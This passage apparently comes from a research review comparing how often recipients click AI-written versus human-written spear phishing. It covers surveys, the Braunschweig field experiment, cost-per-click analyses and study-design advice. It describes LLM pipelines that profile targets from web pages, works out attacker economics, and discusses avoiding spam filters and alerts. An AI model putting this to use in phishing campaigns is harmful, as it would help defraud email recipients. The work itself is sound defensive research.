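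How GPT-4o used the coworker may have mattered more than the amount of detail. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, an invented person mentioned the real coworker, and participants would have clicked on 142 of these (47.3%). The published percentages imply that they would have clicked on only 12 of the other 58 (21%), a lower rate than for emails that used only the employer's name. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o chose the senders itself and the second group had only 58 emails.

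KSL reported that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than messages from a generic organisation. The number probably comes from this survey, but the survey's figure of 2.29 is an odds ratio for a different comparison, between intended clicks on the most detailed emails and on the least detailed. For the comparison KSL described, the rates were 47.3% and 31.0%, a ratio of about 1.5.

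Participants' explanations show that personal details can make a message less convincing. A third of their comments about personalisation were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person rejected an email that asked for lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Of the 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, for example because a colleague would have used Microsoft Teams. A human attacker who knew the workplace might have avoided that mistake, but GPT-4o had only a few facts to work from.

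More detail also made people less likely to report the email. When they rejected the link, they chose to report the email 37% of the time for the least detailed emails and 28% of the time for the most detailed.

### AI emails against an industry archive

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. One group rated phishing emails that five AI models had written from strangers' Instagram posts. The other rated real spear phishing emails from an archive run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Each person saw three phishing emails and two ordinary ones from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

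On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI emails got an average suspicion rating of 2.75 and the archive emails 4.44, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The first group even rated the AI emails less suspicious than the Enron emails, which got 3.11.

The result doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails than criminals do. The archive collects reported emails, so the most successful ones are probably missing. Some of its emails may also be partly AI-written, since AI tools were already available when people reported them. And nobody wrote a human version from the same Instagram posts, so the AI emails differed in authorship and also had the advantage of extra information.

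More importantly, the raters weren't the targets. They could see that an email mentioned a hobby or a recent trip, but couldn't tell whether the detail was right. The researchers therefore say their study measures how plausible the emails seem to a neutral reader, not how well an attack would work. In the BYU survey, where people judged emails about their own jobs, wrong details were a common reason for suspicion.

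### From an answer to a click

Participants in the *Engineered Persuasion* survey knew that every email was simulated phishing and had just answered questions about phishing, which probably made them more careful than they would be with their own inboxes. But choosing to open a link had no consequences, which may have made them less careful. They also had to read every email, so the survey couldn't measure how well a subject line gets people to open one. In the first university field test, about half the recipients of GPT-4's emails never opened them.

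Comparisons with real behaviour suggest that stated click rates can be too high or too low. In the survey, people said they would open the link in 32% to 43% of cases, but in Braunschweig only 10.0% clicked on AI-written spear phishing. By contrast, *When Trust Overrides Caution* describes a realistic simulated campaign aimed at the general public, in which 65% of 20 younger adults and 90% of 21 older ones entered personal information on a fake website. The people and messages differed too much for us to calculate real click rates from stated ones, but these results make it unsafe to assume that real rates are always lower.

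Ratings may be more reliable for comparing messages than for estimating how many people would click. Francia and colleagues take this view of TRAPD. It is reasonable if the artificial setting affects both kinds of message equally, but it might not. Long, detailed messages, for instance, could benefit because readers have been asked to study them.

The Harvard-led experiment of 2024 collected both clicks and ratings, so it offers a small check on whether the two agree. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that participants found the presentation of the AI and expert emails equally trustworthy, and the click rates were also equal, at 54%. The two measures agree here, but because the click rates were the same, the result doesn't show whether ratings would have revealed a real difference in clicks.

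Evidence on personalisation is more useful because the click rates differed. In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues found that personalising AI-written emails almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. In the BYU survey, intended clicks also rose with personalisation, but only by about a third between the least and most detailed emails. The survey had less room for a large increase, since almost a third of responses to the least detailed emails were already intended clicks, and even those emails named the recipient's employer.

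A direct test would ask one group of employees to rate several dozen AI- and human-written emails, and send the same emails to a similar group without warning. If the emails with the best ratings also got the most clicks, whether AI or a person wrote them, researchers could use ratings to compare new models more easily. If AI emails got fewer clicks than human emails with the same rating, a lead like GPT-4's in the BYU study could disappear in a real inbox.

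## The Braunschweig field experiment, published in 2026

Surveys let researchers study personalised phishing without deceiving anyone, but they can't show who would click. Czybik and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to real inboxes as part of TU Braunschweig's regular phishing exercise, which covered 7,741 employees. The team, from BIFOLD (an AI institute at TU Berlin), the French institute Inria and Ruhr University Bochum, presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. An AI system and a human expert each wrote a separate email for every target, and the human's emails drew more than twice as many clicks per message.

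### Who received which email

The researchers searched the web for each address on a list of staff email addresses and found public information about 4,010 people. They found none about the other 3,731, so they sent this group generic phishing emails instead of personalized ones. A random half of the group got a human-written email and the rest got an AI-written one.

Of the 4,010 people with public information, the researchers picked 100 at random to receive human-written spear phishing. They sorted the others into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile the AI system had compiled on each person. In each group, 200 people chosen at random got one of the two generic emails as a control. The other 3,310 people got AI-written spear phishing.

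The human-written generic email was a password reset. For the AI-written one, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted three messages, and the researchers chose the one inviting recipients to a survey about communication within the university.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks / delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
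| AI generic phishing | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human generic phishing | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for AI spear phishing, but it divides clicks by emails sent for that group and by emails delivered for the other three. Using emails delivered for all four groups raises the AI spear phishing rate to 10.4% and doesn't change the ranking.

### How large the human lead was

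The 100 people who got human-written spear phishing were chosen at random from those with public information about them, so the comparison with AI spear phishing is randomised. The parity ratio is 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.62. Even at the top of that range, AI would trail humans by more than a third.

Only 99 human-written emails were delivered, so their click rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 34%. This uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the simple formula. The interval for AI is much narrower, from 9.3% to 11.4%. About nine-tenths of the variance in the log of the parity ratio comes from the human click rate, so another hundred human-written emails would have improved the estimate a lot, and far more than another few thousand AI emails.

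Czybik and colleagues write that no earlier study had compared AI-written and human-written spear phishing. Their table of previous work includes the Harvard-led experiment of 2023 but omits its 2024 successor, which made that comparison with 101 people and found a tie at 54%. The claim does hold for tests as large as theirs, and for tests in which people wrote each email individually, since the experts in the 2024 study sent everyone the same email.

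The results for the generic emails were much closer, with a parity ratio of 0.91 and an interval from 0.66 to 1.25. That interval is too wide to establish equivalence, and each side had only one email, with a different lure. The university's system delivered 89% of the human-written generic emails but only 80% of the AI-written ones, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of dead addresses. Dividing by emails sent rather than emails delivered would lower the ratio to 0.82.

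### Did personalisation triple the click rate?

The paper's headline finding is that personalisation with AI almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. Its figure of 2.74 matches the click rate for all spear phishing (354 of 3,276) divided by the rate for all generic phishing (144 of 3,653). If the figure was calculated this way, it includes the 24 clicks on the human author's emails.

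A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email mostly went to different people. Everyone who got spear phishing had public information online, but 85% of those who got generic phishing did not. This matters because, in the control groups, 5.9% of recipients with public information clicked on generic emails (32 of 547), compared with 3.6% of those without (112 of 3,106).

Among people with public information, AI spear phishing was 1.8 times as effective as generic phishing (interval 1.2 to 2.5). Personalisation clearly helped, but it probably didn't triple the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, the summary from the institute BIFOLD, calls the personalised emails three times as effective in its headline but gives a factor of 2.4 in the text. The 2.4 figure fits the comparison with the human-written generic email alone.

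### A human lead or a weak model

A phishing researcher wrote the human emails, with seven minutes per target. Like the AI system, the researcher used up to five web pages per person and chose from the same invented senders. Most of the AI's emails were conference invitations, requests to collaborate and similar university business, and the shared senders steered the researcher towards the same themes. This removes much of the difference in lures that made the earlier field tests hard to interpret.

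A chain of small models running on the researchers' own hardware produced the AI emails. Each model had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. One model extracted information about the target from each web page, another combined this information into a profile, and a third chose a sender and wrote the email. The researchers did not use a stronger online service because the university's privacy rules restricted where staff data could go, and because a careful attacker might also avoid leaving traces with an AI company.

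Czybik and colleagues chose the models by judging small samples and weighing quality against running time, and did not tune them for the best possible result. Smaller models often failed to produce a well-structured email, so the team gave the email-writing model extra training on invented examples.

The human and the AI therefore had access to the same pages, but the human read them directly, while the model that wrote the emails was given only a summary of extracts. Each step in producing that summary could drop a useful detail or mix up two people with similar names. After reviewing the emails, the researchers concluded that the quality of the profiles was the main weakness. Some of the human's lead may thus come from better reading rather than better writing.

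A small trial supports that explanation. The researchers had ChatGPT compile profiles of a few people who had consented, and judged these profiles better than those from the local models. They didn't send emails based on the new profiles, so they don't know how many more people would have clicked. The AI's click rate would need to be 2.3 times as high to match the human's.

Other experiments suggest that a stronger model would help most with researching targets. The AI system that tied with people in 2024 used GPT-4o to compile its profiles, and Heiding and colleagues rated most of them highly. Brachten found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o mini in emails to a company's staff, but those models worked from demographic and occupational data, so they had little research to do. If model strength matters mainly for finding and sorting information, the Braunschweig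 system was weakest at the step where a better model would have helped most.

The result is therefore good evidence that an expert beat one cheap system, but it doesn't help much in comparing people with the best AI systems of 2026. It also doesn't show that people have regained the lead since the crossing Hoxhunt reported for March 2025, because the AI systems tested had so little in common.

More advanced models could do better than the human result of 24.2%, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound for them. The person had two minutes to write, and someone with more time could also do better. The result also comes from a single expert, and its interval of 17% to 34% covers chance differences among recipients, not differences between experts.

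### Why longer profiles drew fewer clicks

The most surprising result was that people about whom the AI system had compiled the longest profiles clicked on its emails half as often as everyone else. The table also includes the generic emails sent to the control groups, with the human- and AI-written versions combined.

| Profile | AI spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
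| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

For people with long profiles, personalisation barely improved on a generic email, but this explains only a little of the human lead. Without this group, AI's click rate would have been 12.4%, still about half the human rate.

Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to how the models handled the extra material. They measured how much wording carried over from the web pages to the profile, and from the profile to the email. When the models had little material, they kept to the few facts available and wrote short, specific emails. They paraphrased more when given more material, and the emails became less related to the person's actual work.

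The measurements only partly support this. Long and medium profiles both shared less vocabulary with their sources than short ones did, yet people with medium profiles clicked almost as often as those with short ones. The median email reused nearly the same share of the profile's words in each group, 17% for long profiles and 18% for short and medium ones. Since long profiles contain more words, 17% of one may well be more detail in total. The share of emails with the lowest level of topical overlap was 70% for long profiles, 62% for medium and 65% for short. These differences are small compared with the halving of the click rate.

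The measures also count shared words regardless of whether the details were right. A longer profile gives a model more chances to include something false, and false details put people off, as participants' comments in *Engineered Persuasion* showed. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested a system that, like the one in Braunschweig, started from only an email address. Getting the recipient's name right was essential for credibility, and a relevant topic made people much more likely to click.

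People may be better than small models at using a lot of information. *Engineered Persuasion* describes an earlier study, *SpearSim*, in which human writers who received more facts about a target deceived more recipients. If the human writer in the Braunschweig experiment shared this ability, the human lead should be largest among people with long profiles. The paper doesn't break down the human results by profile length, and with roughly 33 emails per group, the comparison would be weak evidence.

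The other possibility is that the people were different. Professors with long publication lists may be more careful, or may receive so many dubious conference invitations that they ignore them all. In the control groups, people with short and long profiles clicked equally often on generic emails (10 of 183 in each case), so there is no sign that the long-profile group was more careful in general. But with so few clicks, one group's true click rate could still be half the other's. The generic emails, about a password reset or staff survey, also wouldn't reveal a specific distrust of academic invitations.

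"Most public information" is an approximation, because the researchers grouped people by the length of their AI-written profiles. A profile can be long because the person is prominent or because the model's writing was wordy. The finding doesn't mean that publishing more about oneself is a defence.

### What each click cost

An attacker may care less about clicks per message than about what each victim costs. AI reaches cost parity when a victim costs no more to obtain with AI than with human labour. Counting a click as a victim, the calculation is

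cost per click = cost per email / click rate

The human author spent 700 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. Converting that time to a cost requires an hourly wage. The Harvard-led preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, used the average US wage of $34.55 an hour and, for a low-wage country, the average Russian wage of $5.47.

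Czybik and colleagues estimate that the AI emails cost $120, with $100 going to about 50 hours on a rented processor and $20 to web searches. This covered emails for all 4,010 people with public information, at $0.03 each. With 10% of recipients clicking, each click cost $0.30.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email, US wage | $4.03 | $0.03 |
| Cost per click, US wage | $16.80 | $0.30 |
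| Cost per click, Russian wage | $2.66 | $0.30 |

Each click on the human-written emails cost 56 times as much as a click on the AI's at the US wage, and nine times as much at the Russian wage. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher budget of $150 for the 3,310 emails sent, which would raise the AI's cost to $0.45 per click. To match $0.30 per click, the human author would have had to work for 62 cents an hour.

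The parity ratio R shows how far AI can trail and still be cheaper. If an AI email costs c, and a human one takes t hours at wage w, AI wins on cost per click whenever

R > c / (w × t)

At the US wage, the right-hand side is 0.03/4.03, or about 0.007, while the measured ratio was 0.43. The AI's click rate could have fallen to 0.18%, or one click in about 560 emails, before the human became cheaper.

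On this measure, AI probably overtook people years ago. Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of a personalised email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell never sent the emails, so their click rate is unknown, but at those prices almost any click rate would have put AI ahead. The price per email has hardly changed since. The Braunschweig experiment adds a click rate measured across thousands of real inboxes.

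The $0.30 leaves out the labour of building the system, so cost parity depends on how many people the attacker can target as well as on the price of running a model. If that labour cost $16,120, as it did for the Harvard-led team's tool, it would add $49 to each of the 330 clicks in Braunschweig and make AI about three times as expensive as the human at the US wage. An attacker would need about 980 clicks, or 9,800 emails, to recover the money. Czybik and colleagues think their own workflow is straightforward to reproduce, so the real cost may be much lower, and an attacker who already has a tool would not have this cost.

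If someone spent a minute supervising each AI email, as the Harvard-led team assumed, a click would cost about $6 at the US wage, still roughly a third of what a click costs when a human writes the emails.

Nobody would write thousands of emails by hand, so for an attacker with that many targets, the realistic alternative to AI spear phishing is often generic phishing. Generic phishing costs almost nothing to write, so spending three cents per email on AI is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra clicks. Among people with public information, AI added about 4.5 clicks per hundred emails for $3, or 66 cents per extra click. That is more than the average of 30 cents per click, but still very cheap if even a small fraction of clicks lead to a theft.

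The paper concludes in its cost analysis that AI spear phishing surpasses manual work "in both effectiveness and efficiency". The efficiency claim is right at scale, but the effectiveness claim is true only if manual work means generic phishing, because the human's spear phishing was far more effective than the AI's.

### When a cheap click is not the goal

Cost per click treats all clicks as equal and failed messages as harmless to the attacker. Neither is true of an attack on a single organisation, where every extra email is another chance for someone to raise the alarm. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models this with two simple formulas. If each email has a chance p of a click and a chance a of setting off an alert, then after N emails

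chance of at least one click = 1 − (1 − p)^N

chance of no alert = (1 − a)^N

At the Braunschweig click rates, an attacker wanting a 90% chance of at least one click would need nine human-written emails or 21 AI-written ones. In the model's illustrative baseline, recipients raise an alert on 1.5% of emails and software on 1%, so the probability *a* that an email triggers an alert is about 2.5%. The human-written campaign would then have an 80% chance of going unnoticed, and the AI-written campaign a 59% chance.

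This assumes that AI and human emails are equally likely to cause an alert, which the Braunschweig experiment didn't measure. Even so, an attacker who wants many victims across many organisations should prefer the cheaper AI emails, while one who needs to get into a particular network quietly has a reason to pay for the better human ones. At the US wage, nine human emails would cost about $36, which is very little for such an attacker.

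### Warned staff at one university

The university's advance warning to its staff probably lowered every click rate. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more often when they had not been warned. BIFOLD also gives the staff's training and the simple models as reasons why AI click rates would be higher elsewhere. That is a reasonable expectation for the AI rate, but the warning and training applied to the human's emails too, so removing them could raise both rates and leave the parity ratio unchanged.

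The exercise also bypassed the university's spam filter. This may have mattered less than expected, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to their attacks. They note that the filter could have caught the campaign by its recurring sender names once that pattern was known. Such filtering would hurt a campaign of 3,310 emails more than one of 100.

Using a single university may have affected the comparison most. The human author was a researcher writing to university staff, mostly about academic matters, and would have known from experience which invitations colleagues take seriously, while the models had to infer this from web pages. The author would not have had this advantage at a bank or a factory, and seven minutes per person might not have been enough to make up for its absence.

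## Why the studies disagree

In Braunschweig, recipients clicked on AI-written spear phishing less than half as often as on a human expert's, while Hoxhunt's agent beat its red teams by 24%. The two tests used different AI systems, human writers and recipients, as did nearly all the others. The table lists the tests from the largest human lead to the largest AI lead, with GovTech last because it published no overall ratio. It leaves out studies that measured only suspicion or had no human-written messages for comparison.

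| Test | AI | Human writers | Personalisation (AI / human) | Different messages (AI / human) | Recipients | Outcome | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-led, 2023 | GPT-4, short prompt | People using expert rules | None / university | 1 / 1 | About 56 | Clicks | 0.43 |
| Braunschweig spear phishing, published 2026 | Small open models | One phishing researcher | Individual / individual | 3,177 / 99 | 3,276 | Clicks | 0.43 |
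| US university, 2023 | GPT-4 | Exercise organisers | Little / none | 3 / 2 | 17,851 | Clicks (data entry) | 0.63 (0.93) |
| Three companies, 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5 | Researchers | Company / none | 3 / 1 | 36,699 | Clicks | 0.66 overall; 0.53, 4.7 and 10.0 |
| Hoxhunt, March 2023 | ChatGPT 3.5 | Social engineers | None / none | 4 / 4 | 53,127 | Clicks | 0.69 |
| IBM, 2023 | ChatGPT | Red team | Industry / company | 1 / 1 | About 1,600 | Clicks | 0.79 |
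| Twitter contest, 2016 | SNAP_R | One journalist | Individual / none | 819 / a few | About 950 | Clicks | 0.88 (or 1.37) |
| Hoxhunt, November 2024 | Agent | Red teams | Individual / not published | Not published | 70,000 for AI | Clicks | 0.91 |
| Braunschweig generic phishing, published 2026 | GPT-4o | Adapted template | University / university | 1 / 1 | 3,653 | Clicks | 0.91 |
| Harvard-led, 2024 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Experts | Individual / group | 26 / 1 | 50 | Clicks | 0.99 |
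| US university retest, published 2025 | GPT-4 | Communications professionals | Matched | 3 / 3 | 9,129 | Clicks | Within 2 points of a tie |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Agent | Red teams | Individual / not published | Not published | 70,000 for AI | Clicks | 1.24 |
| BYU, 2024 | GPT-4 | Students | Individual / individual | 150 / 150 | 25 | Stated intention | 1.31 |
| GovTech, 2021 | GPT-3, edited by people | Red team | Mass phishing on both sides | Not published | 304 | Clicks | AI ahead in two of three exercises |

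The model used is a poor predictor of whether AI or people did better. GPT-4 appears in four rows, with results from 0.43 to 1.31, and results for ChatGPT 3.5 ranged from 0.53 to 10.0 within a single study. The date is not a much better predictor, except within Hoxhunt's series.

The human side is more informative about why the studies disagree. AI mostly led when the competing messages were weak: ones students wrote in a hurry, mass phishing that the red team itself said did badly, and an email asking a financial company's staff to set up a login method they probably already had. Hoxhunt's last round is the exception, because AI led there against professionals. People led clearly when they knew more about the recipients than the model did, had expert rules that the model lacked, or faced small models. Results were closest when the two sides had similar instructions or the same scenarios.

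These patterns suggest causes but can't measure them, because most of the tests differ from one another in several ways at once.

### Thousands of recipients, one email

The main statistical error is treating each recipient as a separate test of the writer, even though everyone who receives the same email is reacting to one piece of writing.

How much this matters depends on how much click rates vary between emails. The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a training experiment that followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre, through eight monthly phishing simulations in 2023. The health system randomly assigned staff to four different sequences drawn from ten emails, so differences in click rate between emails are unlikely to come from differences between readers.

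An email about an Outlook password drew 1.8% of its recipients, and one about vacation policy drew 30.8%, about 17 times the rate. Even an email on a topic related to vacation policy, enrolling for staff benefits, drew only 7.6%.

These ten emails can be paired in 45 ways, and in 29 of those pairs one email had at least twice the click rate of the other. A study that compared one AI-written email with one human-written email could therefore easily report a twofold lead for either side, even if AI and people were equally skilled.

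Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people who receive each message. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in clicking that is due to differences between messages. If every message worked equally well, ρ would be 0 and the design effect would be 1. Dividing the number of recipients by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent recipients who would have provided as much information.

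Ho and colleagues don't report ρ, but their click rates allow a rough estimate. The ten rates average 12.6% and have a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points, so

ρ ≈ 0.099² / (0.126 × 0.874) ≈ 0.09

Suppose ρ is 0.09, each side sends emails to 1,000 people, and 10% of each group clicks. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of ±2.6 points for the difference in click rates, however many different emails each side wrote. With the design effect included, the interval varies greatly with that number.

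| Emails per side | Recipients per email | Design effect | Effective recipients per side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90.9 | 11 | ±25 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 101 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 | 552 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±2.6 points |

The first interval is only rough, since click rates can't fall below zero. But the table shows why sending the same email to more people soon stops helping. A single email can never give more information than 1/ρ independent recipients would, or about 11 in this example. If we assume the same ρ, the 17,751 people who received the human-written email at the manufacturer provide hardly more information about human writers than the 800 who received IBM's.

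A ρ of 0.09 is probably too high for some of the tests. The hospital's emails covered very different topics, and professionals trying to write the best possible email would probably get less varied results. But even a ρ of 0.01 would reduce IBM's 800 recipients per side to an effective 89 and widen the interval around its three-point human lead from ±3.2 to almost ±10 points.

Using the same scenarios on both sides also helps, because much of the variation between lures then cancels out. The university's retest did this, but with only three emails per side. According to *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and the professionals did about equally well when posing as a supervisor, but GPT-4 did significantly better on the timely topic. Each side had only one email per scenario, so this difference could reflect a real strength of GPT-4 or just one good email.

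The same problem can arise with writers, since one person wrote all of Braunschweig's human spear phishing.

### Rating how hard an email is to spot

If lures vary so much, researchers could try to measure their difficulty and allow for it. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), three researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a way to do this in *A Phish Scale*. They argued that organisations should expect click rates to vary with the difficulty of the email. A security team's click rate may rise only because the team sent a harder test.

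The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the current version of the scale. The rater first counts cues, such as spelling mistakes, a misleading link or a generic greeting. There are 23 kinds of cue, and each instance counts, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones add five to the total. More cues make an email easier to recognise as phishing. The rater then scores premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipients' jobs, their organisation and current events. The two scores together determine the email's detection difficulty rating.

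Premise alignment helps explain why the same email can succeed at one company and fail at another. The blocked-account email drew 5.3% of recipients at the manufacturer but only 2.1% at the financial company, where it seems to have fitted employees' experience badly. Rating both sides' lures beforehand, without knowing who wrote them, could have shown the researchers that the comparison there would be lopsided.

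The scale is less suitable for correcting the results afterwards. Avoiding spelling mistakes and other cues is part of writing well, so adjusting for cues would remove some of the skill the test is meant to measure. Adjusting for premise alignment makes sense if the researchers chose the lures, but not if the writers did. The cue count also mixes warning signs with persuasive tactics. For example, posing as a supervisor counts as a cue, yet it was one of the most effective scenarios at the US university.

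### Who gains from the other differences

Unequal personalisation favours the side with more information about the recipient. AI had more information in the Twitter contest and the second Harvard-led experiment, while the red team had more in IBM's test. In Braunschweig, personalised AI emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic emails did from comparable people. Having more information could therefore produce a larger lead than AI had in either Hoxhunt's last round or the BYU study.

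Comparing AI with inexperienced or hurried human writers makes the AI look better. The effect is harder to predict when the researchers write the human messages themselves, as they did at the three companies. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise against using members of the research team as the human participants in such comparisons. Researchers know what the study is testing, so they might try unusually hard or unintentionally settle for a weak email.

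Human help with the AI's messages usually biases the comparison in AI's favour. GovTech's team corrected GPT-3's drafts, and Czybik and colleagues chose the best of three GPT-4o drafts for their generic email. The benefit may now be small, since Heiding and colleagues found no visible gain from human editing in 2024. AI help with the human-written messages is likely to become a bigger problem. Unless researchers forbid it, a professional who writes phishing emails for a test in 2026 may well use a chatbot, which would move the ratio towards 1.

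The hospital data suggest that training does not affect both sides equally. Employees who received training after clicking had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower, on average, than those who received none, but the effect varied greatly by lure. About 1.1% of trained staff clicked on an email about a problem with their account, compared with 3.4% of untrained staff. For the vacation email, the rates were 30.8% and 31.0%. The vacation email's click rate was therefore nine times the account email's among untrained staff and about 27 times among trained staff.

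If that pattern is general, training lowers the score of whichever side uses account warnings. In Braunschweig's generic test and at the three companies, the human-written emails were account warnings and the AI emails were survey invitations, so training would have favoured AI. Braunschweig's advance warning could have had the same effect. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff found the password email less plausible because it resembled earlier exercises, but only two people who clicked on it rated its plausibility.

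Bypassing the spam filter probably favours the side that sends more messages, because a filter would have more chances to learn a pattern from a large campaign, such as the recurring sender names in Braunschweig. How much this matters depends on the filter. The one in Braunschweig caught almost nothing when the researchers tested it. At the hospital, a mistake in two of the months exposed some simulated phishing emails to filtering, and Microsoft's software quarantined nearly all of them.

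Filters can also distort the click counts by opening links automatically. Microsoft's software opened some links at the hospital, so Ho and colleagues removed clicks from Microsoft's addresses. If automatic clicks aren't removed, they push the parity ratio towards 1. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, adding three percentage points of automatic clicks to each would reduce the ratio from 2 to about 1.6.

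Companies that sell security products or services ran five of the 14 comparisons in the table. Alarming results help them sell, which should bias their comparisons towards AI, but messages written by people had the higher click rate in four of the five, using the more exact count for the Twitter contest. Commercial interest may influence when a company publishes and which number it puts in the headline more than the results themselves. The claim that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate in Braunschweig suggests that universities have a milder version of the same incentive.

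### What happens after the click

An attacker usually needs a password or a payment, and many people who click a phishing link provide neither. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) gives figures from the security company Fortra for 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. Of these, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, or about 37% of those who clicked.

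That share depends heavily on the lure. At the US university, it ranged from about 5% for GPT-4's food email to 45% for the human resources email. The parity ratio for passwords is the ratio for clicks multiplied by the ratio of these shares, so GPT-4's supervisor email could be below parity on clicks, at 0.61, but above it on passwords, at 1.29.

Clicks and password entry can also change at different rates. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, by Pistachio, which sells phishing training, starts from 2,473,158 simulations at 1,288 organisations in the year to May 2026. Its findings come from the 648 organisations with complete records, which had 123,692 users. Between the six-month stage of training, when clicks peaked, and the twelve-month stage, clicks fell by 27%, password entry by 41% and reports of suspicious emails by 19% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies may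 be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*).

Measuring only clicks would have missed much of the fall in stolen passwords. But the figures don't show how much individuals improved, because each stage included a somewhat different group of users. Users also received fewer simulations, with an average of 2.8 at twelve months, down from 3.5 at six. If the percentages refer to totals per user, this 20% drop would explain all of the fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks.

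Pistachio's figures on reporting also need care. Users reported 1.3 emails for every one they clicked at three months and 1.8 at twelve months, which the company describes as a shift towards vigilance. But reports peaked at six months, and part of the rise came after that, when the ratio improved only because clicks fell faster than reports.

McKerchar's *Phake phishing* explains that the security company Sophos uses reports of phishing emails as its main measure because one click can be enough to let an attacker in, whereas an early report lets the security team block the site and remove the email from other inboxes. The speed of the first report therefore matters as well as the number of reports. No published comparison of AI and human phishing gives a parity ratio for the share of recipients who fall for the email before anyone reports it, which might be the most useful ratio for a defender.

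Even password entry can overstate success. McKerchar mentions security testers' accounts of people who recognised the fake page and deliberately typed in false details, sometimes insults. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* cites research on real attacks, which found that at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. A few campaigns produced most of the victims, so the large differences between lures also occur outside simulations.

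### A test that could follow the ratio over time

Guidance on comparing AI with people covers much of what a better study would need, but researchers often leave out the details it recommends reporting. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests of AI vision and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Only one of them said how much time the people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues for the related criticism that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. STREAM recommends that developers describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how their performance was elicited and how their test differed from the AI's.

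The first requirement for a phishing study is a human baseline with many messages from many writers. The writers should include novices, ordinary professionals and elite red teams, with a separate parity ratio for each level, because AI might overtake novices years before it overtakes experts. The study should record how many hours each writer spent and whether they used AI.

People and AI should start with the same information about each target. Studies could also separate the effects of research and writing by having people and AI each write some emails from human research and some from AI research. In Braunschweig, this design could have shown whether the small models lost because they compiled poor profiles or because they wrote poor emails.

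The researchers should randomly assign recipients within each organisation and send all the messages during the same weeks. They should also record passwords entered, reports and the time to the first report. Each round should include the strongest models available and a cheap open model of the kind a cautious criminal might run. The researchers should follow STREAM's advice to give the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing, because a model that refuses to write phishing will score badly whatever its ability.

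To track changes over time, every round should also resend a fixed set of old messages to people who haven't seen them. These anchor messages show how much the readers have changed:

AI's gain = ln(new AI rate / old AI rate) − ln(new anchor rate / old anchor rate)

If AI's click rate stayed at 3% while the anchor rate fell from 4% to 2%, the formula would give a gain of 0.69, meaning that AI's messages had become twice as effective against equally careful readers. The anchors should include AI- and human-written messages with many different lures, since the hospital data suggest that people can become more careful about account warnings but not about vacation policies. Researchers would also have to replace anchors that become outdated, and use the old and new ones together for at least one round.

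STREAM also asks developers whether they specified in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. Researchers running a tracking study should set its dates, main outcome and definition of a crossing before the first round, so that they can't wait for a favourable month to announce a crossing.

### Cost and consent

Such a study would be affordable at the level of effort used in Braunschweig. About 6,000 AI emails and 2,100 human ones would give an 80% chance of confirming a true tie within the 0.80–1.25 margin. This assumes that 10% of recipients click on each kind of email, that each email goes to one person, and that emails by the same author are no more alike than those by different authors. Writing the human emails at seven minutes each would take 245 hours, and checking all 8,100 emails for harmful content at a minute each would take another 135. At the average US wage of $34.55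 an hour, this labor would cost about $13,000 per round, excluding the models and running the exercise.

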